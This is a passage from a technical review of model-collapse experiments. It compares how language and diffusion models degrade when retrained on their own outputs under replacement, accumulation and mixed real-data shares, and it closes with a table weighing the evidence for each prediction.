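With independent seeds from the start, all seven models that had lost their variety under replay kept at least 98 percent of their four-word sequences unique. Liu and Han also measured the texts' perplexity, which is how improbable they were according to an older model, GPT-2-large. For five of the eight models, perplexity after three rounds was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three models became incoherent. By the third round, 93 percent of the texts by Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, contained long runs of symbols. Almost every four-word sequence was still unique, so counting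 distinct phrases alone would not have revealed the problem.

Liu and Han say the slow drift of the five models is consistent with the gradual build-up of error in the theory. But these runs also left out the least likely tokens at each step, penalised repetition and filtered the results. Any of these would make even a perfect learner differ from its predecessor, and the design doesn't separate their effects from those of sampling noise. Most settings also had only one run.

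### Where each round's training starts

Each round of a typical language-model loop uses far too little data to determine a whole model, so the result depends on where training starts. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared two starting points over 50 rounds. One loop restarted each round from the original pretrained model, while the other continued from the previous round's weights. Both loops used the same 1,000 passages of technical writing, each 64 tokens long, as prompts and as the real data in the training mixture.

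The researchers converted the models' answers into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning, and tracked how much of the 384-dimensional space the answers filled. They measured this with the logarithm of a determinant, which falls as the answers become more alike. It fell by about 151 when each round started afresh and by about 1,537 when the weights carried over. If each drop is spread evenly over the 384 dimensions, the average squared size along each dimension shrank by about a third in the first case and about 98 percent in the second.

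The starting point had the opposite effect in the regression with too few examples, where starting from zero erased the coefficients and starting from the previous ones preserved them. The results differ because a pretrained model contains what it learned from human text, while a coefficient of zero contains no information. Each fresh start from the pretrained model restores what it learned, much as a pull towards a fixed base distribution would. The loops of Shumailov's group and of Liu and Han had the same protection, so neither is replacement in the strict sense.

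Liu and Han also carried the weights forward, using StableLM-2-1.6B and independent seeds, and found no additional loss over five rounds. The two results may be compatible, because the steepest decline in Gu and colleagues' loop began only around round 20. Carrying weights forward for 50 rounds also means 50 times as much training on top of the original model. Optimiser errors could add up over that time, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of having too little data to determine the fit.

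### Diffusion models that begin to copy

Image generators can also stop producing anything new. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained diffusion models with about 16 million parameters on between 1,024 and 32,768 photographs from CIFAR-10, then retrained them under replacement. They measured the average distance from each generated image to the nearest image in that round's training set.

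With 32,768 photographs, the early models produced new images, but after several rounds the models only copied their training data. The average distance fell almost exponentially, and it fell faster for smaller datasets. With 1,024 photographs, the first model was already copying.

Sampling noise is most severe when a model only copies its training images, because repeated training on its own outputs then amounts to resampling those images. Each image starts as a single copy and is lost for good if it isn't drawn. Of 1,024 originals, only about 160 are left after ten rounds. A model that has learned general features of photographs can combine information from all the images. Having many parameters is harmful here because it makes the network flexible enough to reproduce its training set. The harm doesn't depend on whether several settings of the weights give the same distribution.

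Shi and colleagues link the shift from generalising to copying to the way generated images gather into tight clusters, which makes the next training set easier to memorise. They estimated the entropy of each training set, a measure of how spread out its images are, and found a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the average distance between generated and training images. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are measured. The entropy estimate uses distances between neighbouring training images, and when images cluster, the distance from a new image to its nearest training image also falls, even if the model copies nothing. The paper's side-by-side pictures of generated images and near-identical training images are better evidence of copying.

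One test by Shi and colleagues bears on the cause of the decline. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, which fits one Gaussian to features of the generated images and another to features of real ones, and takes the squared distance between the two. A lower FID is better. Generating twice as many images per round slowed the decline, as expected if sampling noise contributed. But training on a well-spread 80 percent of these images gave an FID of 38.2, compared with 49.5 for training on all of them. If the images were faithful independent samples and sampling noise were the only problem, discarding a fifth of them should not help, so a bias in fitting or sampling probably contributes too. Shi and colleagues leave open which errors cause the clustering.

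### Keeping all earlier data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues claimed that the collapses reported in experiments up to 2024 came from discarding the earlier data, and that accumulating data avoids collapse. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both claims in *Collapse or Thrive?* on Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They fine-tuned versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a collection of about 12,500 instructions with answers, and ran the loop for about ten rounds. The log loss on real test data kept rising in all three models when each round's data replaced the earlier data, but stayed close to its initial level when the data accumulated.

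But by the tenth round, the accumulating models had ten times as much training data as the others, and therefore more training. Kazdan and colleagues removed this difference by training each round on a fixed-size random subset of the accumulated data. The loss then rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They found the same ranking in five settings, including Gemma 2 and a language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gerstgrasser's group had also used TinyStories.

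The order agrees with the earlier calculation for a Gaussian mean. But ten rounds are too few to distinguish an error that stays bounded from one that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The experiment on the largest Gemma model has another weakness. Liu and Han found that its published code requested texts in groups of 64 with identical empty prompts and a single seed, and reused the same seeds in every round. When they ran this request with a stand-in model, it returned 64 copies each of 64 different texts. In the published data for one of the rounds, three quarters of the examples are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. If that round had the usual 12,500 or so examples, those three quarters contained only about 165 different texts.

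With so few distinct texts, sampling noise is much stronger than it would be with 12,500 independent texts. Liu and Han did not estimate how much this affected the results. The contrast between replacement and accumulation probably doesn't depend on this extra noise, since Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast in Gaussian and regression loops, which involve no text sampler. But the speed at which the 27-billion-parameter model declined is poor evidence of how fast it would decline with independent texts.

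Image generators fit the same broad pattern. In the StyleGAN2 loop of Alemohammad and colleagues, the distance from real images doubled and then levelled off. Sampling noise in a regular model with equal batches would raise the squared error by less than two thirds, so a bias in the generator may have contributed. Turgeman and Tirer also tested pure accumulation with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. They started with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 synthetic images in each of eight rounds. The FID rose from 33.8 to 39.7, and the increases became smaller towards the end.

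### How much of the new data is real

That run was one of four with different shares of real photographs in the new batches. Turgeman and Tirer did not label the images as real or synthetic, and each model trained on the whole pool. Because the real photographs in the pool are known, the final results can be compared with those of a model trained on the same number of real photographs alone:

| Real share of new images | Final FID, all images | FID with the real photographs alone |
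|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 25% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

More real data gave better images in every round, as the theory predicts. Recognising and removing synthetic images would improve the FID by about 3 points when they make up a quarter of the new images and by more than 13 when they make up three quarters, which also matches the theory.

The run with 25 percent real data fits the theory less well. Any fixed real share above zero should eventually bring the error to zero, but this run's FID fell from 33.8 to about 27 by the third fit and then stopped improving. For a Gaussian mean with the same batches, the third fit would bring the squared error 4 percent below its first value, and the ninth would bring it 28 percent below. The diffusion model therefore improved faster than the Gaussian at first, but stopped when the Gaussian would have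 kept improving. This comparison is rough because FID and squared error are different measures.

Turgeman and Tirer suggest that the simple training procedure or the small model may be responsible. Another possible cause is a change in the training method. From the fourth fit on, they trained each model in this run by continuing from the previous one with a lower learning rate, whereas they trained all other models from scratch. The improvement stopped just when they made this change. Because the training method changed and there was only one run, the result neither refutes the theorem for Gaussians nor confirms that it extends to diffusion models.

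All four runs also received some real information that the theory leaves out. Turgeman and Tirer used 5,000 additional real photographs to decide when to stop training each model, including those trained without new real photographs. This works like a weak verifier and may have slowed the decline of the fully synthetic run.

Selecting training images that are far from one another can be a simple remedy for a shortage of real data. When Shi and colleagues did this in a loop on human faces, the selection contained 65 percent real photographs by the eighth round, whereas a random subset would have contained 12.5 percent. Their method does not check whether an image is real, but it tends to select real photographs because they lie outside the tight clusters of synthetic ones.

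### Synthetic data from a fixed source

Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples in the training data or their share matters more. They generated 100,000 answers with a single fine-tuned Gemma 2 model, mixed them with real examples in many proportions, and trained a new model once on each mixture. Both the number and the share clearly affected test loss. A simple function of the number explained 59 percent of the variation in test loss, and a function of the share explained 34 percent.

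Adding about a thousand synthetic examples improved the new model when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and a purely real dataset could beat a mix of real and synthetic data containing ten times as many real examples.

The improvement is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the generator had trained on HelpSteer2, so its answers carried information from real examples that the smaller training sets lacked. Once a developer has enough real examples, this information adds little and the generator's errors outweigh its benefit. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory predicts the same change for a source that never improves.

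Some of those errors came from selection. Kazdan and colleagues discarded every answer longer than 512 tokens, which left 55,000 of the 100,000. The synthetic data therefore contained no long answers, however good the generator was. The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from discarding them.

Zhang and colleagues also studied a single round, so their results concern the quality of the data source and give little evidence about how errors build up over rounds. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for translation on text that it or other language models had generated, and it did worse than when fine-tuned on human translations. They linked the difference to more errors and a less varied vocabulary in the synthetic data. Combining the outputs of several models helped but did not always close the gap.

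### Testing identifiability itself

None of these experiments varies identifiability alone. Kazdan and colleagues' comparison of three model sizes comes closest, because a larger network has more redundant weights. Accumulation protected all three sizes. But a larger model has also already learned more and fits its data differently, so a difference between sizes would have been hard to attribute to identifiability.

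A direct test would compare two networks that can compute exactly the same functions. The second could be a copy of the first with each weight matrix replaced by the product of two matrices of the same size, which adds many equivalent settings of the weights but no new functions. Both networks would go through the same loop, with independent seeds, unaltered sampling and as much data as possible. If redundant weights are harmless in themselves, the two should stay equally close to P* as long as training fits the data fully and does not penalize large weights. With such a penalty, the network with the extra matrices should lose weak patterns sooner, as the slope with two weights did.

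The table sets out how the main predictions have fared so far:

| Prediction | Evidence from neural models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement increases the error | OPT-125m lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity in nine rounds; log loss rose in three sizes of Gemma 2 | Supported, but altered sampling or repeated texts affected both experiments |
| Independent sampling noise does its damage slowly | With independent seeds, seven models kept at least 98% of four-word sequences unique for three rounds (Liu and Han) | Supported for variety of wording; three models became incoherent for other reasons |
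| Accumulation keeps the error bounded | Gemma 2 over about ten rounds (Kazdan and colleagues); FID from 33.8 to 39.7 over nine fits (Turgeman and Tirer) | Consistent, but too few rounds to rule out slow growth |
| Subsets of constant size from the accumulated data give an intermediate error | The same order in five settings, two of them with language models (Kazdan and colleagues) | Supported |
| A larger real share gives a better model | Final FIDs of 9.7, 13.5, above 27 and 39.7 for real shares of 100%, 75%, 25% and 0% (Turgeman and Tirer) | Supported, with one run for each share |
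| Any constant real share eventually removes the error | With 25% real data, improvement stopped after the third fit | Not confirmed; the training method changed at the same point |
| A fixed, imperfect source does harm once real data are plentiful | Synthetic answers helped Gemma 2 only with about 1,024 real examples or fewer (Kazdan and colleagues) | Supported for a single round |
| Systematic bias does more damage than sampling noise | A replayed seed cut unique four-word sequences from 98% to 15% in three rounds (Liu and Han) | Strongly supported for replayed seeds; not isolated for beam search |
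| Redundant weights alone do not change the distribution | No direct comparison among these experiments | Open |
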